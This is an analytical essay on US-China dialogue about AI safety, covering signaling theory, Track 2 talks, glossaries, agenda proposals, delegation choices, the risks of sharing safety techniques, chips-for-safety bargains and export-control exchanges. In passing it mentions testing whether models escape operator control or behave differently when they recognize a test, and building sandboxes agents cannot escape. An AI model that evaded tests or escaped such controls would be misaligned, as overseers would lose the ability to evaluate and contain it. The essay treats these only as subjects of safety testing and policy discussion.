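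Fearon was mainly concerned with how states show resolve. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked when a costly signal can reassure. He found that it can if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The gesture must be risky enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it, yet safe enough that an honest state would. Holding back a model for two months might qualify, because a state bent on winning a race loses more from the delay than a state that would settle for parity. Signing a statement of principles burdens both about equally, so it does not help a rival tell them apart. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found that players' behavior moved in the directions it predicts.

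Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* shows that even a private threat can be informative, because making one dangerously changes how a rival sees the state that made it. If Beijing privately warned that it would treat an intrusion by American AI agents as an attack, Washington might start preparing for a conflict. Beijing would have reason to accept that risk only if it meant the warning. Trager also finds that war can break out because a determined state chose not to reveal its determination.

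In an AI dialogue, officials would mostly describe tests, rules and worries rather than make threats or sacrifices. The question is what a listener can safely infer from these descriptions.

### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes an approach that requires neither trust nor binding agreements, though agreements would be welcome. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls it "AI safety in parallel". Under this approach, each country would keep developing AI and reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does.

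One purpose of talks in this scheme is to help each side make its own systems safer, through limited exchanges about emerging threats and ways to test for them. Sheehan thinks Americans have more experience in technical research on frontier safety but could learn from how China runs mandatory registration and testing of models, without copying its censorship. He admits that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. He suggests that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

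Dialogue is also meant to let each side see what the other is doing about safety, so that neither has to assume the worst. It can make each side more confident that the other understands the technology and its risks, but it cannot build the same confidence in the other's intentions.

Understanding is easier to judge because it is hard to fake in front of someone who has it. Suppose a Chinese official says that his country tests whether models can escape a human operator's control. An American who runs such tests can ask how the testers get a model to show everything it can do, what result would stop a release, and what the last round of tests missed. An official who has done the work will have answers, some of them unflattering, and probably questions of his own, while one reciting a brief will keep returning to principles. He can prepare for the obvious questions, but each answer leads to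 more questions, and his answers have to agree with one another, with what his delegation said last time and with what Chinese labs have published. To keep this up for a day, China would have to send people who understand the risk, so the Americans would be right to conclude that it has such people.

Detailed answers are also more than pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places communication on a continuum from cases where speakers can lie freely to cases where they can withhold information but cannot lie. A description of a test that another laboratory could repeat falls some way toward the second end, because that laboratory might discover that the description is false.

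A poor answer is harder to interpret than a good one, because an official ordered to say nothing about a secret program may sound much like an official whose country has no program. Even an excellent answer leaves intentions uncertain, since an engineer can understand a danger while working for a government that has decided to run the risk. Sheehan accepts this and calls the impression gained in talks a source of data about what the other side might do, to be read alongside an analysis of its interests.

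### What unofficial talks have corrected

The two official sessions on AI left almost no public record of what anyone learned, so the evidence comes mainly from unofficial talks. The best documented of these is the Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where Xiao is deputy director. It began in October 2019 and has continued through two changes of American president. CISS (2026) reported that more than 40 people attended the 14th round, in Munich in February 2026.

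Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, has led the American team. The Chinese team, as listed in CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), includes two retired senior colonels, specialists in law and computing, and a few members who preferred not to be named.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by 2024 the two teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force, and should operate under appropriate human oversight. They had also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed this last point in Lima in November 2024. Kahl later cited their affirmation with pride, but its timing does not prove that the dialogue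 caused it.

These messages are coarse in the cheap-talk model's sense. A government could keep the nuclear promise and still put AI into the systems that warn of an attack. In an essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao of CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun proposes that the two sides go through those systems step by step to find the specific risks.

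The dialogue most clearly corrected the suspicion that the other side does not understand what it is building. Participants described this in Brookings' 2025 webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were among the most useful things the teams did. People who wanted to rush out military AI had been arguing that precautions at home were pointless because the other side was ignorant of the dangers and would take none. He said that reading the Chinese memos allowed the Americans to counter that argument. This fits Sheehan's distinction well, because the memos showed that Chinese experts knew how AI fails, but they did not show what the Chinese military would do about it.

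The teams also worked on vocabulary and published two parallel glossaries, the American *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (Brookings, 2024) and the Chinese *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (CISS, 2024). A sponsor of the dialogue has nevertheless called the result a common glossary. According to CISS, by February 2023 the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two teams had worked through 25 together. They did not try to force a shared definition, and the two glossaries show why that would have been difficult.

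The American list follows the Pentagon in defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. It counts such a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The Chinese list follows a paper that Beijing submitted to the United Nations, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon must have at least five features:

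- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in its mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns and expands its own functions beyond what humans can predict.

A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it falls outside China's "unacceptable" class because a person can stop it. If the two presidents announced that they opposed unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American reader might think China had given up a whole category of arms, when it had ruled out only a narrow class that few generals would want. Writing down both definitions lets officials see the difference before they sign anything.

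The work has since moved to terms that matter for frontier models. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks in February 2025, and each team gave its own definitions for nine of them. The Munich round a year later covered "loss of control", which Yuyuan Tantian also expected the official talks to discuss.

Scenario exercises showed where the two sides misread each other, which definitions could not do. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the exercises, told the webinar that she wrote the accidents so that nobody could tell which country had caused them. At some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The choice of scenarios also exposed misreadings, because each side put forward the dangers that worried it most. A team that has to pick one danger reveals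 more than a team that says it is concerned about all of them, just as a seller reveals more by saying which good is better than by praising them all.

Participants in a separate Track 2 series had similar experiences. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports interviews with two of the Americans. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, said the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their views in print. The other, a former senior official, described an exercise in which a faulty algorithm caused one invented country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The players soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon had already done extensive work on safety and openness. The official thought this persuaded the Chinese that general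 principles were not enough.

Talks can also leave a worse impression. The same official recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans objected, he asked whether that would mean one dead American. He may have been joking, but the Americans remembered it.

### How far beliefs changed

Nearly everything known about these corrections comes from participants who have spent years on the talks and want them to continue. No known study has recorded what American and Chinese participants believed about the other side's AI safeguards both before and after a meeting. Organizers could do this without much difficulty by asking each participant, before and after, to privately estimate the chance that the other country tests for a given danger. Even a clear change would concern only a few dozen experts, and would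 not show that officials with power over budgets and weapons had changed their minds too.

The participants make modest claims about the dialogue's results. Xiao said in the webinar that the teams had built understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the governments had limited their progress. Ryan Hass of Brookings described the progress as "very jagged" in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026) and said that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing.

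Better measurements exist for the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), Katagiri and Min analyzed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis and found that material actions shaped officials' perceptions more than any diplomatic communication did. Private messages were more precise than public statements, even though theory treats public statements as more credible. Officials were swamped with information, and public statements added to the noise.

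For AI, the finding suggests that officials can learn more from a closed meeting than from a speech such as Bessent's in November, and that what each country's labs and regulators do will matter more than either. But Berlin was a contest of resolve in which both sides had strong reasons to bluff. Private talks could work better when they concern a danger that both governments fear.

### When the concern is feigned

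A state might profess concern about AI safety because its rival wants to hear it. Chinese officials could describe careful testing in the hope that Americans would slow down, while Chinese labs did no such testing. Each side suspects the other. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reported a warning from Yuyuan Tantian that safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China's technological rise.

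In the cheap-talk model, such a deception works only if the receiver underestimates the sender's bias. A receiver who knows the bias discounts what he hears, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. A delegation that spent two days discussing its fears of runaway AI, sincerely or not, might lead its counterparts to underestimate its bias. Experts who come to trust each other at such meetings may be especially vulnerable, because a counterpart's sincerity is poor evidence of his government's plans.

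Under Sheehan's approach, deception would do limited harm, since neither country relaxes its precautions based on what the other says. But if officials never act on what they learn in the talks, the talks cannot slow a race either. Once Washington moves even a little less hastily because it believes that Chinese labs test their models, it has something to lose if that belief is false, so it needs evidence from outside the talks.

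Some of that evidence is available in the United States. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American laboratories can run their own tests on them. If Chinese officials say that a safeguard stops a model from helping with pathogens, testers can try to get past it. Such tests reveal nothing about models that a company keeps to itself. Analysts can also follow how China applies its rules, because a regulator that has delayed or refused a release has materially harmed a Chinese company. Yarhi-Milo, who studied how officials and intelligence agencies assessed Soviet intentions, discusses the similar idea that observers draw conclusions from actions unrelated to military strength, such as pulling out of a foreign intervention or joining a binding international organization.

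Intelligence agencies would still have to determine whether the tests described in the talks took place, whether they included unreleased and military models, and whether anyone stopped work after a bad result. It would also help to know what Chinese officials tell one another about AI risk when they don't expect Americans to be listening, since they then have no reason to perform for Washington. An agency that finds no sign of cheating may have missed it, so finding none is only weak evidence of compliance.

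Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, compared AI safety with cybersecurity. Governments spent a long time on norms of responsible behavior in cyberspace, but they lacked the technology to verify compliance and ended up accusing one another of violations. He hoped that AI safety, being more technical, would offer firmer common ground.

Dialogue and intelligence collection can also help each other. The former official interviewed by DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a spy's report would get the American message to Beijing faster. What a delegation says can also tell analysts where to look. If a Chinese official says that a company postponed a model in March after it failed a test, analysts can search for signs of the delay, but a general statement that China attaches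 great importance to safety gives them nothing to search for.

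## Keeping the agenda narrow and sending the right people

Officials can discuss only a few subjects in that kind of detail in one meeting, and only if someone in the room has worked on them. The choice of topics and delegates therefore heavily affects what a dialogue can achieve. The two governments had trouble with both at their first attempt.

### What went wrong in Geneva

When Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to the talks held in Geneva in May 2024, the White House spoke of addressing the risks of advanced AI, while Xinhua said only that the governments would set up a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published before the talks, pointed out this difference and warned that "AI" in such meetings could mean anything from face-swapping apps to a robot apocalypse.

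Some Chinese experts had the milder end of that range in mind. In a January 2024 article, which CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University thought the idea of a superintelligence wiping out humanity sounded a little like science fiction. They expected the two countries to agree more easily on crime, terrorism and fake videos than on weapons, and they wanted both countries to avoid misusing export controls.

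In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the US sent technical experts to discuss AI's extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer works on China and AI at the Carnegie Endowment and convenes unofficial talks between the two countries.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) confirms that Beijing also brought officials from the ministries that handle much of its AI policy. Beijing put a diplomat in charge of them, while the American co-chairs, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, both held technology posts.

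An agenda can fail because each delegation has prepared for a different conversation, or because delegates spend the time on complaints that the other side has no power to resolve. The Geneva talks seem to have had some of both problems. Brookings had warned that the new channel might become a "ritual airing of grievances", and had advised the Chinese to leave out chip controls and the Americans to leave out domestic surveillance. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, without saying what kind of misuse they meant, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

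Each complaint takes up one sentence in the official summaries, and outsiders do not know how much of the day was spent on it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that politics and trade crowded out the discussion of risk. They also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary mentions, so their account may not be reliable on every point.

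Opinions also differ on how badly the talks failed. China-US Focus (2024) noted that observers had not expected any decisions or joint statement. Singer sees no meaningful progress, whereas AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the session with producing the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons that November. The timing is consistent with that claim, but also with the rival claim that unofficial talks laid the groundwork for the statement. A poor agenda does not fully explain why no second round followed, since a new and less interested administration took office in Washington eight months after the session.

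### Looking for overlap in documents

Negotiators can reduce the risk of mismatch by finding out beforehand which problems both countries already recognize. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, did this by reading what each side had written for its own people. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because governments write those partly for foreigners.

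The researchers read each document line by line in the original language. They labelled every relevant passage, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk it described, the method of governance it proposed, or both. Two of them independently graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled differences between their grades by discussion. "Strong" meant that most of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement with clear differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

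| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; the system is unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
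| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on computing power and data; liability; pilot schemes |

The study sorts topics into these grades but does not rank them within each grade. Export controls would fall under limits on computing power, where the overlap was weak.

Dangerous capabilities received a "moderate" because the American and Chinese tests measure different things. American documents focus on how much easier a model makes it to build a chemical or biological weapon, compared with searching the internet. A safety benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute did cover hazardous chemicals, but as text that a model should not produce, under a "content security" heading that also included gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a nerve agent and still fail the American one by helping someone solve a production problem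 without naming the agent. In a meeting, both delegations could truthfully say "we test for chemical weapons" and mean different things.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that official talks cover evaluating models for capabilities that affect national security, and keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors. They do not conclude that governments should start with the subjects graded "strong". They would leave reliability and robustness to technical standards bodies, watermarks to an industry coalition, and newer ideas about governance to unofficial dialogues. This makes sense if the purpose of a meeting is to learn something, because countries that already agree about reliability have less to learn from each other about it.

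The study's American half is outdated because much of it came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese half relies more on companies, which issued 13 of the 30 documents. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they labelled passages, and they caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

The two countries have probably moved closer since 2024, at least on testing. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary evaluations of high-risk frontier models before release. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to his company's.

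### Asking people who have negotiated

We cannot tell from documents whether a topic would be workable in a meeting. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked thirteen people about this and published their answers in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six were involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would lead to real progress) and value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

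Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility:

- nuclear risk;
- the use of new models to find and close holes in open-source software.

The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly everything and also saw the topics as more urgent.

The officials' two choices are easy to understand. On nuclear risk, delegates could build on the leaders' 2024 statement. Companies in both countries use much of the same open-source software, so fixing a flaw in it protects both, and the Americans would not have to hand over the model that found it. Kimmel warns that this work would still take close cooperation.

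When value was also counted, the leading topics became AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and, again, nuclear risk. Kimmel recommends a working group on the first three that would begin with low-effort exchanges of information. Software repair dropped out of the leading group, presumably because respondents thought it would do less to prevent a catastrophe.

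Kimmel found these people through his professional contacts and some referrals, and the groups are very small. If one of the seven officials had given a rating of 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. All seven were American, so their feasibility scores are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept. Their experience may also have made them too pessimistic, while people who take part in unofficial talks have reason to be optimistic.

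The poll does not independently confirm the document study either, because Kimmel took some of the twelve topics from Siddiqui and colleagues. It is best read as advice from thirteen informed people. The gap between the groups is still interesting, because the people with the most experience of official talks expected the least from them.

### The competing agendas

Several experts have proposed whole agendas. Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. In an article published by Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want a regular exchange among technical specialists, without negotiations. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua follows the International AI Safety Report in sorting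 the possible topics into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The table below also includes the three items that Yuyuan Tantian listed for November.

| Proposal | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhu, January 2024 | Each country's AI rules; detecting AI-made text and video; crime and terrorism; misuse of export controls; shared principles | Arms control on strategic weapons, as out of reach for now |
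| Singer, May 2026 | Methods of testing for extreme risks; red teams | Chips in return for safety; a general détente on AI; sensitive prompts and biological knowledge |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; failures that could cripple infrastructure; ways to test for and reduce these risks | Export controls; Chinese access to American models; pressure on China to restrict open models; binding commitments |
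| Xiao, September 2026 | Misuse by non-state actors; malfunctions of frontier models; effects on children, jobs and education | No topic by name |
| Yuyuan Tantian, October 2026 | A common classification of risks; incident notices; a wider setting with more countries | No topic by name |

The American authors write at length about what the agenda should exclude, while the Chinese authors mostly add topics. Xiao concedes that Beijing had not published an agenda or specific aims by early September, which left Americans to shape many of the proposals. China's negotiators may not have wanted to reveal their priorities early, but naming no exclusions also leaves Beijing free to bring up chips in the talks.

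Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is a partial exception. According to AI Safety in China, she wants talks limited to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and autonomous systems that escape control. She also wants mutual exchanges and says China would not accept a passive role in a framework that Washington alone had defined. In her view, narrow limits would stop Americans from using "AI security" as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange.

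Americans disagree about whether the talks should limit anything. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ask too much of early meetings, though red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other a little. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, made a related point at a Brookings event in October. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he thought arms control was not a suitable model because the two countries saw the risks too differently and had too little data.

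At the same event, Sheehan said delegates to a technical exchange could, for example, compare ways of testing a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, or discuss how to build a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that an AI agent can't escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, without first negotiating what it must disclose.

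These proposals are more compatible with Yuyuan Tantian's list than they seem. The account argues that the two sides can't coordinate until they agree on what counts as a major risk. An American who would rather compare tests could still find that discussion useful, because defining "serious loss of control" requires examples, which test results supply. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for evaluating models, which The Straits Times reported in November, would give delegates material for it.

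Preventing misuse by non-state actors looks like the easiest place to start. It was Bessent's original purpose for the talks, Xiao calls it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and it did well in Kimmel's poll. But it leads quickly to the harder subject of open models. Most leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and change them, including the terrorists and criminals both governments want to keep away from powerful AI. The Wire China presents this as a shared interest, because a disaster involving an open model could turn the public in both countries against all such models. MacCarthy and Schonander would let delegates discuss how to make open models safer, but warn that China would see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Washington encourages open models at home, so it would have trouble explaining why China should not.

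A delegate could avoid this trap by asking how developers can build safeguards that still work after someone else modifies the model. Nobody has solved that problem, and a solution would help both countries. Asking whether China should publish its models at all would probably lead to a repeat of the Geneva talks.

### Who should be in the room

Xiao identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialist groups know most about frontier risks, while governments make policy and handle crises. A delegation of scientists may therefore lack the authority to agree even to another meeting, and a delegation of ministers may not know which questions to ask.

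Rumors circulated in the summer of 2026 that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body. Triolo thought such a senior figure would help only if both sides also brought people who knew cybersecurity, intelligence work and AI laboratories. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly advise Washington to match the rank of China's delegates but also bring technical specialists from the relevant agencies. Chan explained in October that rank still matters because official talks show Chinese institutions that their leaders approve of the subject, and without that approval they may not engage.

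In the end Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent. The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that they met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters for what they expected to be a full day of talks on trade, AI and other issues. Both were senior economic officials, so the mismatch of 2024 was gone, but neither runs an agency that tests AI models.

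The choice of Treasury makes some sense. Bessent already had a working channel to He, which is hard to build. Treasury is also responsible for the stability of the banks, and Bessent had warned banks that criminals could use AI to attack them on a large scale. Bessent also seems to value the subject, since he named the AI talks as one of the May summit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment.

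It also has drawbacks. Bessent bargains with He over tariffs, and he suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the American frontier. Americans were then debating whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from US models. When Bessent also offers to compare safety tests, his counterpart may reasonably wonder what he wants in return. Bessent told an audience in New York in November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Reciprocity is a trade negotiator's term, and it fits awkwardly with an exchange in which each side is supposed to improve its safeguards whatever the other does.

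The two governments could keep the benefits of Treasury's lead if Bessent and He opened the dialogue, approved its topics and left the detailed work to others. Xiao wants a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and Kimmel also recommends a working group. For each topic, both teams should include someone who has done the relevant testing, even if that person is not well known.

Many of those people work for AI companies. Singer wants the US government to consult them closely because they have relevant knowledge and can spot when an answer would reveal a trade secret, but to bear in mind that they have their own interests. Kimmel suggests a public call for comments, like the one the US government held for its trade board with China, so that laboratories and researchers could tell negotiators which safety work requires the other country's involvement.

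Experts also need to feel safe attending. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than they used to. She wants them to be able to disagree openly without worrying that a technical discussion will make it harder for them to travel or work abroad. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

### Whether sharing tests gives away capability

The most serious objection to these agendas is that the Americans could help China build stronger AI while trying to make it safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways in which this could happen:

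- **Direct use.** Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well. The same technique can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology.
- **Conversion.** A test of whether a model can hack a computer can also serve as practice material for a model that is learning to hack.
- **Insight.** Researchers who study the inner workings of models for safety reasons have sometimes found ways to build more efficient ones, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

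RAND also worries that if safety work makes military AI more reliable, armies may use it in more places. American officials once had a similar fear about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. They had shared the idea with the Soviet Union, but worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) adds that a partner could plant a hidden weakness in jointly built software. It also distinguishes research that advances the whole field from research that helps a rival catch up. It concludes that shared protocols, and methods for verifying what others are doing with AI, may be the most suitable areas for cooperation. RAND prefers non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident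 reporting, and notes that Americans could learn from China, whose AI regulations already require some form of incident reporting.

The proposed agendas include biological and cyber threats, where the two governments' interests seem closest but the details of a test are also most dangerous to share. Singer would let delegates discuss testing methods, such as how to organize a red team, but not specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data. Sheehan would move the conversation to broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchange proved too risky.

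Sheehan would share a hypothetical technique that makes models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. This technique falls somewhere in between, and whether Americans should share it depends on more than the ratio of those two gains.

The effect of sharing the technique depends partly on who already has it. If it is new to both countries, both gain 2 percent and neither moves ahead. If American laboratories already use it, only the Chinese gain. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. An American hawk could say that 2 percent is most of the remaining lead, though the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The estimate also supports Sheehan's argument, because a country that has nearly caught up has less to gain from American hints. He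 adds that future safety advances may come from China, in which case a ban on sharing would hurt Americans.

The other is how people behave afterwards. Suppose the technique cuts the chance of a serious accident by 25 percent each time someone uses a system. If users then felt confident enough to use such systems a third more often, the expected number of serious accidents would return to its original level. RAND's point about brakes is therefore valid, but behavior would have to change by a fairly large amount to cancel the benefit.

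RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most of these secrets anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to keep the contents of dangerous tests secret. It applies less to discussing who runs the tests, how long they take or what result would stop a release, because none of that makes a model more capable.

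### What a narrow agenda leaves out

A dialogue about red teams would not address chip controls, accusations of copied models or competition for markets, which cause much of the distrust. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued after the Geneva talks that governments cannot fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship. Xiao makes a similar point about 2026, when Washington asked to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and restrictions, some of them on grounds of AI security. Some American critics worry instead that a modest agenda makes it easy for both governments to talk and do nothing, which they may want because a meeting gives them something to include in a summit document and makes them look responsible. Kimmel takes this worry seriously.

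Kimmel replies that some disputes already have a place in economic talks and should stay there, and that the two sides will never agree on others, such as censorship. Cooperation could still reduce several dangers to both countries. That seems right, but the two governments will find it harder to meet when one has just taken action against the other in one of these disputes.

Xiao proposes that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. This would address the timing of the disputes without putting them on the agenda. Washington may still hesitate, because delaying a sanction for a meeting would reward Beijing for agreeing to meet. A short pause that applied equally to both countries would be easier to defend than a longer one that Beijing could extend by scheduling more talks.

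The charge that narrow talks are for show is harder to answer in advance. Reporters can check whether a working group has met again with the same people, but they cannot easily tell whether those people said anything useful.

### Chips for safety

A "chips for safety" bargain would have the United States ease export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. Singer says Washington rejected the idea in 2024 and should reject it again. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out any such exchange. McGuire wants tighter controls, wants the dialogue to leave them out, and thinks that even escalating them need not prevent cooperation on safety.

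Sheehan argues that AI safety is a changing problem that takes sustained effort from people who want to solve it. He doubts that a government would make that effort as a half-hearted concession to a foreign power. If Chinese officials want only to bargain, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

The deal is doubtful for two further reasons. Chips are easy to count, but a foreign government would struggle to check how carefully a laboratory tests its models, so Washington would be trading chips for something it could not inspect. The deal would also give China a reason to delay safety measures, because any measure it adopted now could not be traded for concessions later. Washington would have the same reason to delay if China ever had something comparable to offer.

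The Chinese case for discussing export controls is that they are already part of AI security, since Washington justifies them on security grounds. On this view, leaving them out would mean accepting the American definition of the subject. Wang and Zhu listed the misuse of export controls as a problem of AI governance because it could destabilize the supply chains on which the whole industry depends. Xiao adds that technical cooperation needs a minimum of confidence, which new restrictions undermine. After the Geneva meeting, Geopolitechs suggested that China might be linking export controls and AI security in this way.

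None of this requires Beijing to trade cooperation on safety for access to chips. Wang and Zhu asked for the two countries to discuss avoiding misuse, and Xiao asked for restraint around the time of meetings. The American arguments against a trade are strong, but Chinese delegates may still be right to see a connection between safety and chips. The better argument for keeping chips off the agenda is that the people who know how to test a model for biological risks do not set export policy, so any time they spend discussing it is wasted.

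Washington would find it easier to keep to that position if the president did too. Fudan University researchers noted that after the May summit in Beijing, US Trade Representative Greer said chip controls had not been a major topic. They also noted that Trump said the next day that the issue had not come up, then that it had, and that "something could happen on that". Those remarks would give a Chinese delegate good reason to keep raising chip controls.

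## The separate channel for export controls and trade in technology

If chips stay off the AI agenda, officials still have to discuss them elsewhere. Washington and Beijing argue about chips, company blacklists and rare earths (metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons) in their economic talks. In 2023 they also opened a small exchange where export-control officials could explain their rules to each other. That exchange was largely separate from the tariff negotiations that Bessent and He Lifeng now lead, who also lead the AI talks.

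### An exchange for explaining the rules

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, agreed on the export control enforcement information exchange in Beijing on 28 August 2023. The US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* calls it a platform "to reduce misunderstanding of U.S. national security policies". The two ministers also set up a working group on commercial issues, which included companies, so business complaints had a separate forum.

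The exchange met for the first time the next day, at the commerce ministry in Beijing. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at the Commerce Department, led the American side. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023), the Americans described how they expected end-use checks to work. In these checks, US agents confirm that a Chinese buyer has handled a controlled product properly. The American delegation also began to explain its procedures, and said it was targeting certain behavior, not China as such.

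During the trip, Chinese officials asked Raimondo to lift controls on some advanced technologies and to withdraw Biden's order restricting American investment in Chinese technology. She refused both requests and told reporters that "there's no negotiation" on national security.

End-use checks suited this kind of talk because both sides could gain from the same visit. When US agents can't complete a check, they may put the buyer on the Unverified List, which makes it harder for that company to buy American goods. Chinese officials could therefore help Chinese companies by letting the agents in. In August 2023, the US removed 27 Chinese parties from the list after completing checks on them.

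They did so before the exchange had met, so the exchange can't have been the cause. In September 2024, Axelrod praised China's improved cooperation but dated the improvement from the end of the coronavirus lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). Former Commerce officials interviewed for Inside U.S. Trade's *Former officials* had expected the exchange to bring the United States little benefit and disagreed about whether it should have started.

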